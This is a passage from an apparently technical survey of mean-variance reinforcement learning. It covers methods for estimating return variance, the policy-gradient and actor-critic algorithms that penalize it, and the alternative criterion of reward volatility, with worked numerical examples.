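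Their remedy is to estimate J first and then require M(s) ≥ J(s)² at chosen states. With J fixed, this is a linear constraint on the weights for M, and they prove that an iterative method finds the constrained solution. The constraint made all the estimated variances in the chain positive, but it does not ensure that the estimates are accurate.

Tamar and colleagues also tested LSTD on a simulated pinball maze, where a policy steers a ball around obstacles to a target while random noise disturbs its speed. The state is the ball's position and velocity, but the features recorded only which of 2,500 tiles the ball was on. LSTD produced a map of the standard deviation from 3,000 runs. For comparison, the researchers computed the sample variance from 500 new runs from each of 2,500 starting points, or 1.25 million runs. This comparison overstates LSTD's advantage, because each run provides a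 sampled return for every tile the ball crosses, and the sample-variance method used only the return from the starting point.

The map contained information that the mean could not provide. The mean time to the target grew roughly in proportion to distance, but the standard deviation did not. One area before the first turn was riskier than the point farthest from the target.

### Longer returns and data from another policy

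TD(0) relies on the estimate for the very next state, while the sample-variance method waits for the whole return. Many TD methods use a mixture of the two,

G^κ = R + γ[(1 − κ)J(S′) + κG′^κ],

where G′^κ is the same mixture computed from the next state. The trace parameter κ lies between 0 and 1. Most papers call it λ, and write TD(λ) and LSTD(λ), but here λ is the risk-aversion coefficient. With κ = 0 the mixture is the one-step target of TD(0), and with κ = 1 it is the full return.

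When J is correct, the variance of the mixture satisfies the direct recursion with γ²κ² in place of γ². In the example with rewards of 0 or 2, setting κ = 0.9 gives a variance of 2.91 instead of 5.26. An estimate for κ below 1 therefore measures how noisy the learning target is, and using it in a variance penalty would understate the risk.

The noise in the target is what interested White and White (2016), in *A Greedy Approach to Adapting the Trace Parameter for Temporal Difference Learning*. They choose κ separately for each state as

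κ = e²/(σ² + e²),

where e is the error in the estimated mean and σ² is the variance of the full return. If the estimate is accurate compared with the noise, κ is close to 0 and the learner relies on the estimate. Otherwise it gives more weight to observed rewards. To estimate σ², they extended the second-moment method to mixed returns with any κ, to discount factors that vary from state to state, and to off-policy data, which means data from a different policy than the one under evaluation.

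Learners usually correct for off-policy data with the ratio ρ, the probability of the chosen action under the target policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Multiplying returns by these ratios keeps their mean correct but can greatly increase their variance. The second moment of the reweighted return has an effective discount factor of ρ²γ²κ², which can exceed 1. If the target policy always takes an action that the data-collecting policy takes half the time, ρ is either 2 or 0, and ρ² averages 2. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 1, the effective discount factor averages 1.62, so the variance of the reweighted return is infinite.

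The reweighted returns can have high variance even when the target policy is quite safe. A variance penalty requires the variance of the ordinary return under the target policy. The learner can estimate this by multiplying each update of the variance estimate by the importance sampling ratio ρ, without reweighting the returns, so the discount factor for the variance stays at γ².

White and White tested their method on rings of 10, 25 and 50 states, with 100 runs for each setting. They set negative variance estimates to zero. Choosing κ with exact values of the mean and second moment consistently gave the best results, and using learned values usually gave worse ones. The tests show that variance estimates are useful for choosing κ, but they don't show how accurate the learned estimates were, because White and White measured errors only in J.

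### Two learners in series

Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, turn the direct recursion into an algorithm with two TD learners. One learns J in the usual way. The other receives the square of the first learner's TD error as its reward, discounts by γ², and updates its estimate V by

V(s) ← V(s) + α′[δ² + γ²V(S′) − V(s)].

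In the tabular case, V stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative and the step size α′ is at most 1, because each update averages the old estimate with a nonnegative number. The published version, *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods for Estimating the Variance* (Sherstan, Ashley and colleagues), credits Sato, Kimura and Kobayashi with the simplest form of this algorithm, from 2001. It also shows that, in the tabular case, the variance estimate is off by at most 3ε if the squared error in J and the accumulated covariance between TD errors and later errors in J are both at most ε. This covariance made the direct estimate inaccurate in the workshop example.

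Sherstan and colleagues compared the direct method with White and White's second-moment method in a chain of four states followed by a terminal state. Each reward came from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, κ was 0.9, and they averaged 30 runs. When both learners had a step size of 0.001, the two methods performed similarly. When the learner for J had a step size of 0.01 and the other learner 0.001, the second-moment method's variance estimate first fell well below zero, while the direct method's rose smoothly to the correct value. With the step sizes reversed, both methods overshot, the second-moment method by more.

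The example with rewards of 0 or 2 helps explain why the step sizes matter. When J and M are correct, each new reward moves M towards either 85.26 or 125.26, which are 20 below and 20 above its true value. If the step sizes are equal, the reward also changes J² by almost the same amount in the same direction, so the noise nearly cancels in M − J². With unequal step sizes, it does not cancel. The direct method avoids this problem here because δ² is always 1, so every update has the same target, 5.26.

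Sherstan and colleagues found that the second-moment estimates were noisier even when they fixed J at its true values. This is also consistent with the explanation above, since a fixed J cannot offset the noise in M.

Another experiment added random errors to the true J and kept it fixed for 80,000 steps in each of 120 runs. The second-moment estimates were closer to the true variance on average but varied much more. The direct estimates were too high on average but had the lower mean squared error. The table above suggests why. Estimated means of 9.9 and 10.1 lead to second-moment variances of 6.31 and 4.20, which are both wrong but average 5.25, while the direct estimates are slightly too high in both cases. A designer with a single set of estimates cannot rely on this averaging, so the direct method is usually the safer choice.

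With off-policy data, the direct and second-moment methods estimated the variance under the target policy equally well, but the second-moment method was noisier for reweighted returns. The published version also reports significantly better results for the direct method with linear features, although its theory covers only the tabular case. Sherstan and colleagues expect the difference between the methods to grow when returns are large, as in a helicopter task where a crash is penalized by a million points.

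### How much experience is enough

Convergence proofs do not say how long learning takes. Peng (2026), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data*, gives such a guarantee for the second-moment method when the learner sees one continuous sequence of steps and updates only the state it is in. Let H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead matter. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps sufficient to bring both the mean and the variance within ε of their true values in every state, with high probability, is of order

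ϱH⁵/(μ_min ε²) + h.

Here ϱ is the largest possible value of the off-policy ratio, and equals 1 if the policy under evaluation produced the data. μ_min is the long-run fraction of time spent in the least visited state, and h is the longest average time to get from one state to another when the process runs backwards.

The result holds for ε up to 1 and requires a finite number of states, a table of estimates, rewards between 0 and 1, and a data-collecting policy that can reach every state from every other. The step sizes must follow a particular decreasing schedule. Peng also clips the estimated variance to between 0 and H²/4, the largest variance possible for a return between 0 and H.

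For the mean alone, the formula has H³ in place of H⁵, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first term by 1,000 for the mean and by 100,000 for the variance. Much of this gap comes from measuring both errors on the same absolute scale, even though the mean can reach H and the variance can reach H²/4. As a fraction of these maximums, the main error term shrinks at the same rate for both.

Peng proves that no method can do much better than TD learning for the mean, but the variance result gives only an upper bound on the number of steps needed. The bound describes how that number grows, and its constants are too large for practical guidance. For example, for a single state with γ = 0.9, the prescribed step size for M stays at its maximum for about the first two million steps.

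### Why evaluation is easier than optimization

For a fixed policy in a known model with n states, J solves n linear equations. Once J is known, M solves another n. The variance is then M − J², so the squared term that makes optimization difficult only has to be subtracted here.

Estimates of the remaining variance in each state are not enough to choose the actions that optimize J. In the two-step gamble with λ = 4, either recursion correctly evaluates the plan of always taking the extra reward. But σ² is zero after the gamble whatever the agent does, so an agent that improves its plan one state at a time keeps this plan, even though a better one exists. The variance added by taking the reward after good luck appears one step earlier, in δ².

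Evaluating every policy would avoid this mistake, but a task with 50 states and two actions in each has about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies, even counting only those that depend on just the current state. Evaluation is enough when there are few policies to compare, as in Tamar and colleagues' example of an investor who can only choose among several expert-designed funds. When there are many, actor-critic methods such as the one in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2021) use variance estimates to adjust a policy gradually.

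## Policy-gradient and actor-critic algorithms

When a task has too many policies to compare one by one, an agent can start with any policy and improve it in small steps. The policy then depends on adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. A policy-gradient method estimates the gradient of the objective, which is the direction in θ that increases the objective fastest, and moves θ a small step in that direction. A single run is enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient when the objective is the mean return, but not when it is the mean minus a variance penalty. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

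### The gradient and its product term

The mean return is a sum over all possible runs, each contributing its probability P times its return G. Only P depends on θ. Since ∇P = P∇log P, the gradient of the sum is again an average over runs:

∇E[G] = E[GZ], where Z = Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ).

Here π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken at step t. The probabilities of the environment's own moves do not depend on θ, so they drop out, and the agent can compute Z, called the score, without a model. This is the likelihood-ratio method. The same argument gives ∇E[G²] = E[G²Z]. Since Var(G) = E[G²] − (E[G])²,

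∇(E[G] − λVar(G)) = E[GZ] − λE[G²Z] + 2λE[G]E[GZ].

In the workshop, suppose the agent runs fast with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The score is then 1 − p after a fast run and −p after a slow one. With p = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the three terms are 0.75, −6.45 and 4.425, which add up to −1.275, so the agent should run fast less often.

The last term is difficult to estimate because it multiplies two expectations. If the agent takes both factors from the same run, it gets G × GZ = G²Z, which averages 64.5 in the example, while the true product is 22.1. The whole estimate becomes GZ + λG²Z. Its average is the gradient of E[G] + λE[G²], so the penalty on variance becomes a bonus for large squared returns. In the workshop the estimate averages +7.2, and the agent learns to run fast more often. Tamar and colleagues compare the problem to estimating a variance from a single observation.

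A larger batch reduces the bias but does not remove it. If the agent multiplies the average of G over n runs by the average of GZ over the same runs, 1/n of the pairs come from the same run, so the bias is 1/n of its size for a single run. With 10 runs, the workshop estimate averages −0.43, which has the correct sign but only a third of the correct magnitude.

### Two batches of runs

The direct remedy is double sampling. The agent estimates E[G] from one batch and E[GZ] from another, and because the batches are independent, the product of the estimates is correct on average. Two runs under the same policy are enough:

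θ ← θ + β[G₁ − λ(G₁² − 2G₂G₁)]Z₁,

where β is a small step size and the subscripts number the runs. With a batch of n runs, the agent can also multiply each run's GZ by the average return of the other n − 1, which uses all the data and has no bias. This is ordinary stochastic gradient ascent, with one time scale and the usual convergence to points where the gradient is zero.

With complete runs, double sampling requires only two independent runs under the same policy. Much of the literature treats it as a serious obstacle. *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2018) states that an unbiased estimate requires a simulator that can draw two next states from the same state and action. But in that paper's setting, each run ends when the process returns to a fixed state, so two successive runs under an unchanged policy are independent. The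 agent does have to hold its policy fixed for a second run before each update, which is a greater burden when runs are long or expensive, or when the agent has to learn before a run ends.

### Fast averages and a slow policy

Tamar and colleagues avoid the second run by keeping running estimates J of the mean and V of the variance. After each run, the agent makes three updates:

J ← J + α(G − J)

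V ← V + α(G² − J² − V)

θ ← θ + β[G − λ(G² − 2JG)]Z

The old value of J depends only on earlier runs, so it is independent of the randomness in the current one. But earlier policies produced those runs, so J is out of date whenever the policy has changed. The algorithm therefore uses two time scales. The policy's step size β shrinks faster than α, the step size for J and V, so that β/α goes to zero. For example, if α = k^(−0.6) and β = 1/k after run k, α is about 40 times as large as β after 10,000 runs. The policy then changes slowly enough for J and V to track it.

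V is needed because Tamar and colleagues set a cap v on the variance instead of a fixed λ. They maximise

E[G] − c·max(0, Var(G) − v)²,

where c sets the cost of exceeding the cap. Differentiating this shows that λ in the policy update should be 2c·max(0, V − v). It is zero while the variance is below the cap and grows with the excess.

Penalizing the square of the variance's excess over the cap lets the algorithm reach policies that no fixed λ selects. In the workshop example with a cap of 42.75, the best policy is one of these, a coin toss between the two speeds. With c = 0.01, the objective has a maximum near p = 0.52, where the variance is 44.6. Some excess always remains when the cap matters, because the penalty is zero at the cap, but with c = 1 the excess shrinks to about 0.02.

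Tamar and colleagues prove that θ converges with probability one to a local optimum of this objective. They assume that every policy keeps returning to every state and that the objective has bounded second derivatives and at most countably many local optima. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

Their test is a portfolio problem. An investor holds a liquid asset with fixed interest and can repeatedly move a fixed fraction of the available cash into an illiquid one. The illiquid asset pays more, at a rate that switches randomly between high and low, but it cannot be sold for several steps and may default. The reward at each step is the logarithm of the investment's growth, so that rewards add up. Capping the variance at 20 gave a safer policy with lower gains than maximising the mean alone.

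A version that maximised the Sharpe ratio almost never bought the second asset, a result that Tamar and colleagues leave for further research. The gradient offers a likely explanation. It points in the same direction as the gradient of the penalized objective with

λ = E[G]/(2Var(G)),

so when the mean is positive, the effective risk aversion grows without limit as the variance falls. The safer the policy becomes, the more strongly each update favors further safety.

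### Perturbed policies for discounted tasks

The updates so far use complete returns, which are never available in a discounted task that doesn't end. An actor-critic algorithm uses estimates instead. Its critic learns the mean return J and the second moment M by TD learning, and its actor uses these estimates to adjust the policy.

*Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs* (Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) points out that the usual actor-critic gradient for the mean return J does not extend easily to the second moment M. The recursion for M contains the term 2γRJ(S′), whose derivative includes ∇J(S′), so the actor would need the gradient of the mean return from every state, not just the start state. The gradient of J also weights a state visited after n steps by γⁿ, while the gradient of M weights it by γ²ⁿ, so the two require different samples.

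They therefore compare the current policy with a slightly perturbed one. The algorithm draws a random sign Δᵢ, either 1 or −1, for each parameter θᵢ and simulates the policies with parameters θ and θ + εΔ, where ε is small. It estimates the derivative of J with respect to θᵢ as

(J⁺ − J)/(εΔᵢ),

where J⁺ is the critic's estimate for the perturbed policy. The difference J⁺ − J includes the effects of all the other perturbations, but their signs are independent of Δᵢ, so these effects average out. Two simulations are enough for any number of parameters, while changing one parameter at a time would take two simulations per parameter. A second version draws the perturbations from a normal distribution.

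With M⁺ defined in the same way and all estimates taken at the starting state, the updates are

θᵢ ← θᵢ + β[(1 + 2λJ)(J⁺ − J) − λ(M⁺ − M)]/(εΔᵢ)

λ ← λ + η(M − J² − v).

The risk-aversion coefficient λ rises while the estimated variance is above the cap v and falls while it is below. The algorithm keeps λ and the policy parameters θ within fixed limits. The designer doesn't have to choose λ. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh consider this an advantage because people can more easily state an acceptable variance than how much mean return they would give up to reduce variance.

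The critic updates on the fastest of three time scales, the policy on a slower one and λ on the slowest. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh prove that, for small enough ε, the algorithm converges to the neighborhood of a local saddle point, where no small change in θ improves the objective for the final λ. If λ ends below its upper limit, the final policy also satisfies the variance cap. However, the theorem concerns the critic's estimate of the variance, which can be far from the truth when the set of features is limited, so the actual variance may exceed the cap.

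Unlike the squared excess, the adjustable λ can also make the desired policy unstable. In the workshop with a cap of 42.75, the gradient is zero for the coin-tossing policy at λ = 1/27, but the score has a minimum there. A slight change in p therefore pushes the agent towards one of the two speeds, where it stays until λ has moved far enough to push it back. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh acknowledge that their algorithm could stop at such an unstable point and suggest extra randomness in the policy to prevent this, but in the workshop that point is the policy the designer wants.

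They do not prove a convergence rate for the full algorithm. They argue informally that, with λ fixed and the critic already accurate, the error in θ should shrink in proportion to the inverse cube root of the number of updates, so reducing the error tenfold would take about a thousand times as many updates. They also propose versions that estimate the curvature of the objective and take Newton steps. These were generally more accurate in their experiments but must invert a matrix at every update. Panda and colleagues credit Sangadi and co-authors with later finite-sample bounds for an actor-critic that uses perturbed policies.

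Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh tested the algorithms on simulated traffic signals. The cost was the number of vehicles in the road network, which also determines delays, and the variance cap was meant to make delays more predictable. The risk-sensitive algorithms had a higher average cost but a lower variance than their risk-neutral versions.

### Replacing the mean with a second variable

Liu and colleagues remove the product with the target variable from the section on time inconsistency. For a fixed target y, the objective E[G − λ(G − y)²] is the expectation of a function of one run, and a single run gives an unbiased gradient. The agent can then improve θ and y together. The paper works with the peak of the quadratic utility, a = y + 1/(2λ), and alternates between

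a ← a + α(2G + 1/λ − 2a)

θ ← θ + β(2aG − G²)Z.

Substituting y back into these rules gives

y ← y + 2α(G − y)

θ ← θ + (β/λ)[G − λ(G² − 2yG)]Z.

These are the updates of Tamar and colleagues for a fixed λ, with y in place of J. The dual variable is a running mean of the returns. The reformulation adds a single function that both updates are designed to increase, so neither variable has to converge before the other changes. The algorithm has one time scale, and its step sizes can be constant.

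The order of the updates reintroduces a little of the original bias. The agent mixes the current return into y with weight 2α before it updates θ, so the two factors of the product are not quite independent. In the workshop, a weight of 0.01 changes the average estimate from −1.275 to about −1.19. The convergence proof allows for this kind of error, which is proportional to the step size.

Liu and colleagues prove two results, assuming that the gradients and the noise in their estimates are bounded. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the expected size of the gradient goes to zero. If the step sizes are constant and proportional to 1/√N for N runs, the expected squared gradient is at most of order 1/√N, so halving the bound takes four times as many runs. This bound was the first finite-sample guarantee for a mean-variance policy-gradient algorithm. It applies to an iteration picked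 at random from the N, not to the last one, and a zero gradient does not guarantee a local maximum.

The experiments used the version with shrinking steps and covered three tasks. The first was the portfolio problem of Tamar and colleagues. In the second, an investor has options to sell an asset at a set price below its starting level or buy it at a set price above, and must decide when to exercise them as the price moves up or down. In the third, a buyer either accepts the current cost of an item or pays to wait, while the cost rises and falls at random until a deadline. Liu and colleagues searched a grid of λ values for each algorithm. The table gives mean returns, with standard deviations in brackets.

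| Algorithm | Portfolio | Options | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient without a penalty | 29.170 (1.177) | 0.2477 (0.00922) | −1.4769 (0.00754) |
| Tamar and colleagues | 28.575 (0.857) | 0.2240 (0.00694) | −2.8553 (0.00415) |
| Plain gradient ascent on θ and the dual variable | 29.679 (0.658) | 0.2470 (0.00679) | −1.4805 (0.00583) |
| Liu and colleagues | 29.754 (0.325) | 0.2478 (0.00482) | −1.4767 (0.00456) |

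The new algorithm had the highest mean in every task and the lowest standard deviation in two. But a fully trained policy gradient without a penalty should have at least as high a mean as any risk-averse method using the same policies. In the portfolio task, the unpenalised method's mean was lower, which suggests that it had not finished learning or had stopped at a poor local optimum. The test is therefore mainly evidence that the new algorithm was easier to train. The methods in the two bottom rows support this, because they maximise the same function but their standard deviations on the portfolio task differ by a factor of two.

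In *Mean-Variance Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Expected Quadratic Utility Maximization*, Kato, Nakagawa and colleagues (2021) also object that, although Liu and colleagues start from a variance cap, it appears in their objective only as a constant and does not affect the updates. To meet a particular cap, the designer has to find a suitable λ by other means. A squared penalty on variance above the cap would make the cap affect the updates, but it would also bring back the product of expectations, which the dual variable could not remove.

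### Aiming at a fixed peak

Kato and colleagues give up the penalized objective and train the agent to maximise an expected quadratic utility, E[2aG − G²], with a fixed peak a. The update is

θ ← θ + β(2aG − G²)Z.

This is the policy update of Liu and colleagues with a constant a. It has one time scale, needs no estimate of the mean and gives an unbiased gradient from a single run.

Maximising this utility is the same as minimising the average squared distance of the return from a, which equals (a − E[G])² + Var(G). A policy that maximises it therefore has the lowest variance among policies with the same mean. If no policy's mean return exceeds a, it also has the highest mean among policies with the same variance, which makes it efficient in Markowitz's sense. Otherwise, the agent may sacrifice reward to bring its mean down to a. Kato and colleagues suggest checking during training that the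 average return stays below a.

A fixed peak can select efficient policies that a variance penalty misses, such as the workshop's medium speed, which has a mean of 29 and a variance of 28. With a = 43, the medium speed's average squared distance from the peak is 14² + 28 = 224, while slow and fast running both have 225. But the medium speed is best only for peaks between 42.5 and 43.25, a narrow range that a designer who does not know the available means and variances would have to find by trial.

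The efficiency result also assumes that the agent finds the global maximum, but a gradient method may not find it. In their experiments, Kato and colleagues obtained more efficient policies than with the earlier methods, which they attribute to the simpler gradient. Their method gives less direct control, because the parameter *a* does not fix the variance or the rate at which the agent trades mean for variance.

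### A spread penalty at every step

The nonparametric actor-critic that Panda and colleagues published in September 2026 has two time scales instead of the three in an earlier method with a separate variance critic. In place of the variance in its stated objective, E[G] − λVar(G), the new method uses σ̂, the spread of value estimates discussed in the first section, clipped at an upper limit. In the version that keeps a table of action values Q(s, a), the update is

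Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α{R + γ max over a′ of [Q(s′, a′) − λσ̂(s′, a′)] − Q(s, a)}.

For a fixed σ̂, this is Q-learning, the standard method for learning the value of each action, with a penalty of λσ̂ for every action after the first. It therefore maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards minus these penalties. That sum contains no squared mean, so it has a Bellman equation but is not the stated objective.

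The recursion would penalize variance too heavily even if its variance estimate were exact. The process from the previous section pays 0 or 2 dollars at each step and, with γ = 0.9, has a mean return of 10 and a variance of 5.26. If σ̂ were exactly 5.26, the recursion would converge to 10 − 47.4λ instead of 10 − 5.26λ. The variance of the return already covers all future rewards, so subtracting it at every step counts the same risk many times.

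The table-based version can also miss a risk entirely, because it chooses actions by Q alone and Q(s, a) does not include the penalty for action a itself. In the workshop, all the risk comes from the choice of speed, because the second hour's reward is certain once the machine has jammed or survived. Even with exact variances, fast running has a Q of 31 and slow running has a Q of 28, so the agent runs the machine fast for every λ. The actor-critic version avoids this mistake by also subtracting the penalty for the current action, but it still repeats the penalty at later steps.

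The convergence theorem for the actor-critic applies only to the penalized objective built from σ̂, which the proof treats as a fixed cost. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that this objective's stationary points generally differ from those of the objective that uses the true variance, and that the difference vanishes only as λ goes to zero.

The algorithm nevertheless reduced variance in their tests. In a 12 × 12 grid with a reward of 50 at the goal, the rewards in a central region were random but no lower on average than elsewhere. Over 10 training runs, the table-based version with λ = 0.1 cut the variance of the return from about 3,000 to about 500 without much change in the mean. In a continuous version of the task, the variance fell by 40 to 50%. These tasks suit the method because any sufficiently strong penalty on places with noisy rewards sends the agent around the central region.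 The agent does not have to adjust how much risk it takes later based on the rewards it has already received.

In the superconductor case study, the version based on the history of the value estimates lowered the standard deviation of the return from 6.78 to 2.52 at λ = 0.01, while the mean fell from 58.84 to 56.59. The standard deviation rose to 4.16 at λ = 1, so a larger λ was not always safer. The version with several tables also reached 2.52, at λ = 0.1, but at λ = 0.01 its standard deviation was 5.55, higher than the 4.48 it had without a penalty. The two versions are the same algorithm when λ = 0, yet their standard deviations there were 6.78 and 4.48. Much of the difference between the reported reductions of 63% and 44% therefore comes from the baselines.

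### Noise from squared returns

An unbiased gradient estimate can still be too noisy to use. With J equal to the mean return, the factor in front of Z in the policy update is

G − λ(G² − 2JG) = G − λ(G − J)² + λJ².

The last term is the same for every run and the score Z averages zero, so λJ²Z has no effect on the average update. It does add noise in proportion to the square of the mean.

In the workshop with p = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the true gradient is −1.275, while the estimate from a single run has a standard deviation of 56. The agent would need to average about 1,900 runs to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient. Adding 100 dollars to every return would not change the true gradient or the best policy, but it would raise the standard deviation to 901.

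Subtracting a baseline removes this noise. If V is the variance, the update

θ ← θ + β[(G − J) − λ((G − J)² − V)]Z

has the same average as before, provided that J and V come from other runs. Its standard deviation in the workshop is 2.2, whether or not returns are 100 dollars higher, so about three runs do the work of 1,900. The basic update rules of Tamar, Liu and Kato and their colleagues do not include a baseline, though Tamar and colleagues mention this family of techniques as a possible improvement.

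A baseline does not help with rare returns far from the mean. A return ten times as far from the mean as usual contributes a hundred times as much to the squared term, so one unusual run can outweigh many ordinary ones. The variance of the estimate depends on the fourth power of these distances, so estimating the variance of returns reliably may take far more data than estimating the mean.

### Local and global optima

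Even without noise, small steps can lead to the wrong policy, as the two-step gamble showed. In the workshop, both speeds are local optima for any λ between 1/30 and 1/24, and the starting policy determines which the agent reaches. With λ = 1/28, fast running scores slightly more than slow running, but an agent that starts with p below 1/3 still moves towards slow running. It is sensible to start from several policies and keep the best result, but in a large task this doesn't guarantee finding the best policy.

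*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018) concludes from the NP-hardness results that guaranteeing a global optimum is impractical, and gives this as the reason for using local search. Global guarantees require extra structure or a different criterion. Zhong and co-authors, cited by Panda and colleagues, prove that an actor-critic algorithm with very large neural networks finds a globally optimal policy, but they constrain the long-run variance of single-step rewards, not the variance of the total return.

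## Variance of single-step rewards and variance of the total

The variance of the total return is hard to optimize because it depends on how the rewards at different steps combine. Some methods penalize the variance of the individual rewards instead. This makes the theory and algorithms much simpler, but it changes the objective, so an agent whose total return never varies can still receive a large penalty.

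### Reward volatility

Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, define the new quantity for discounted tasks. Suppose an observer picks one step of a run at random, the first with probability 1 − γ, the second with probability (1 − γ)γ, the third with probability (1 − γ)γ², and so on. Let R be the reward at that step and r̄ its mean under the policy, which equals (1 − γ)E[G]. The reward volatility is

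Var(R) = E[(R − r̄)²],

and the agent maximizes r̄ − λVar(R). Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, penalize a third quantity, the variance across several reward signals that score the same output of a language model.

Volatility leaves out the covariances between rewards at different steps, which are part of the total-return variance. It still limits that variance:

Var(G) ≤ Var(R)/(1 − γ)².

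The quantity (1 − γ)(G − E[G]) is a weighted average of the deviations R − r̄ in one run, with weights (1 − γ)γᵗ. The square of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the squares, so averaging both sides of this inequality over all runs gives the bound.

The bound can be exact or very loose, as four reward streams with γ = 0.9 show:

| Rewards | Volatility | Bound on Var(G) | Var(G) |
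|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2, new coin toss at every step | 1 | 100 | 5.26 |
| 0 or 2, one toss for the whole run | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 or 1.5, one toss for the whole run | 0.25 | 25 | 25 |
| 10, then −10/γ, repeating | 111 | 11,111 | 0 |

The first two streams have the same volatility, but above-average and below-average rewards largely cancel out in the first and never do in the second. For independent rewards with a constant mean, the bound is too high by a factor of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 19 here and 199 for γ = 0.99.

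Lowering volatility can also raise the variance of the total. The first and third streams both have a mean return of 10. An agent that penalizes volatility prefers the third, although the variance of its total return is almost five times as high.

A designer who uses volatility as a substitute for total-return variance also has to adjust λ. Inserting the bound into the penalized objective gives

E[G] − λVar(G) ≥ [r̄ − (λ/(1 − γ))Var(R)]/(1 − γ).

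To maximize a lower bound on the original score, the agent therefore needs a volatility coefficient of λ/(1 − γ), which is 100λ for γ = 0.99. When the bound is loose, this coefficient makes the agent far too cautious.

### Swings that cancel out

The last stream in the table comes from an example by Bisi and colleagues. The agent can repeat a cycle with rewards of 10 and then −10/γ, or one with rewards of 1 and then −1/γ. The discounted rewards in each cycle sum to zero, so both policies have a return of 0 in every run, but their volatilities are 100/γ and 1/γ.

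Now suppose the first payment is 50 cents higher in the wild cycle and 25 cents higher in the calm one. With a penalty on total-return variance, the wild cycle always scores higher, because neither return varies. With a penalty on volatility and γ = 0.9, the calm cycle scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.001.

The right choice depends on whether anyone acts on the interim results. An investor who looks at a portfolio's value only at the end of the year has no reason to avoid the wild cycle. But if a bank closes a trader's positions after any daily loss of more than 5 dollars, the trader never gets to the next gain. Bisi and colleagues have such cases in mind when they argue that most investments need a stable daily profit and loss.

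The designer could instead put the loss limit into the MDP, as a state in which trading ends. The total return would then reflect the risk of hitting the limit, so penalizing its variance would take the swings into account. Penalizing volatility is more useful when the designer knows that large swings cause trouble but cannot model exactly how.

### One Bellman equation for reward and risk

For a fixed policy, r̄ is just a number, and the squared deviation (R − r̄)² is an ordinary reward. The discounted sum of these deviations from state s therefore satisfies

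X(s) = E[(R − r̄)² + γX(S′)].

This equation has the same discount factor as the equation for the mean return, whereas the recursion for total-return variance has γ². An agent can therefore combine reward and risk into one reward, R − λ(R − r̄)², and learn a single value function for it.

The policy gradient is equally simple:

∇(r̄ − λVar(R)) = E[∇log π(a|s) Q(s, a)],

where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s under the combined reward. Although r̄ changes with the policy, it adds no further term. The average of (R − y)² is smallest at y = r̄, so a slight change in r̄ has no first-order effect.

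In practice the agent has to estimate r̄. If it uses one batch of runs for everything, the estimated volatility has a bias equal to the variance of the estimate of r̄. This bias shrinks as the batch grows. Removing it completely would take three independent batches, while double sampling for the variance of the total needs two.

The Bellman equation only evaluates a given policy. When the agent changes its policy, r̄ changes too, and so does the penalty in every state. But this works in the agent's favor. If r̄ is the mean reward under the old policy and r̄′ the mean under the new one, then

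new score = E′[R − λ(R − r̄)²] + λ(r̄′ − r̄)²,

where E′ is the average under the new policy. The last term is never negative. A new policy that does better with the old r̄ held fixed therefore also does better on the true objective.

### Safe updates and two financial tests

Bisi and colleagues use this property to adapt Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a method for maximizing the mean return that limits how far each update can move the policy. Let A(s, a) be the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average in that state under the combined reward. Their version, Trust Region Volatility Optimization (TRVO), relies on the inequality

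new score ≥ old score + E[A(s, a)] − (2εγ/(1 − γ))D.

The average is over states that the old policy visits and actions that the new policy takes. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and D is the largest divergence between the old and new action probabilities in any state. ε is the largest absolute value of the average advantage in any state. An agent that maximizes the right-hand side at every update never lowers its score, since it can always keep the old policy. The practical algorithm approximates this step, as TRPO does, so it loses the formal guarantee.

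Bisi and colleagues first tested volatility optimization on a version of the portfolio problem of Tamar and colleagues, with the change in liquid assets as the reward at each step. They trained agents with many values of λ and plotted the resulting trade-offs. In this task, a plain policy gradient on volatility, used as a substitute for total-return variance, reached almost the same combinations of mean and total-return variance as the method of Tamar and colleagues, and it achieved lower volatility.

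The second test used daily prices of the S&P 500 stock index from the 1980s to 2019. Each day of a 50-day episode, the agent could buy, sell or hold no position, and it paid a fee for every change. Its inputs were the last ten daily price changes, its current position and the time left in the episode. TRVO achieved better trade-offs than TRPO trained on the transformed reward (1 − e^(−cR))/c, a utility function that grows more slowly for larger rewards. That alternative became unstable when c was large. TRVO also beat the plain policy gradient, which had not finished learning after the same number of updates. Bisi and colleagues leave to future work tests in live markets, where conditions may differ from the training data.

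### Alternating between a target and a policy

Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that standard algorithms cannot directly use the reward r − λ(r − r̄)², because it changes with the policy. They replace r̄ with a target variable y and repeat two steps:

1. Set y to the mean reward r̄ of the current policy.
2. Find the best policy for the reward r − λr² + 2λry.

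The second reward is r − λ(r − y)² without the constant −λy². For a fixed y, step 2 is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the designer can use any existing algorithm, including those that learn from stored data. Because the penalty applies to each reward separately, the state does not have to include the reward collected so far, which Xia and Yu's method for the total requires.

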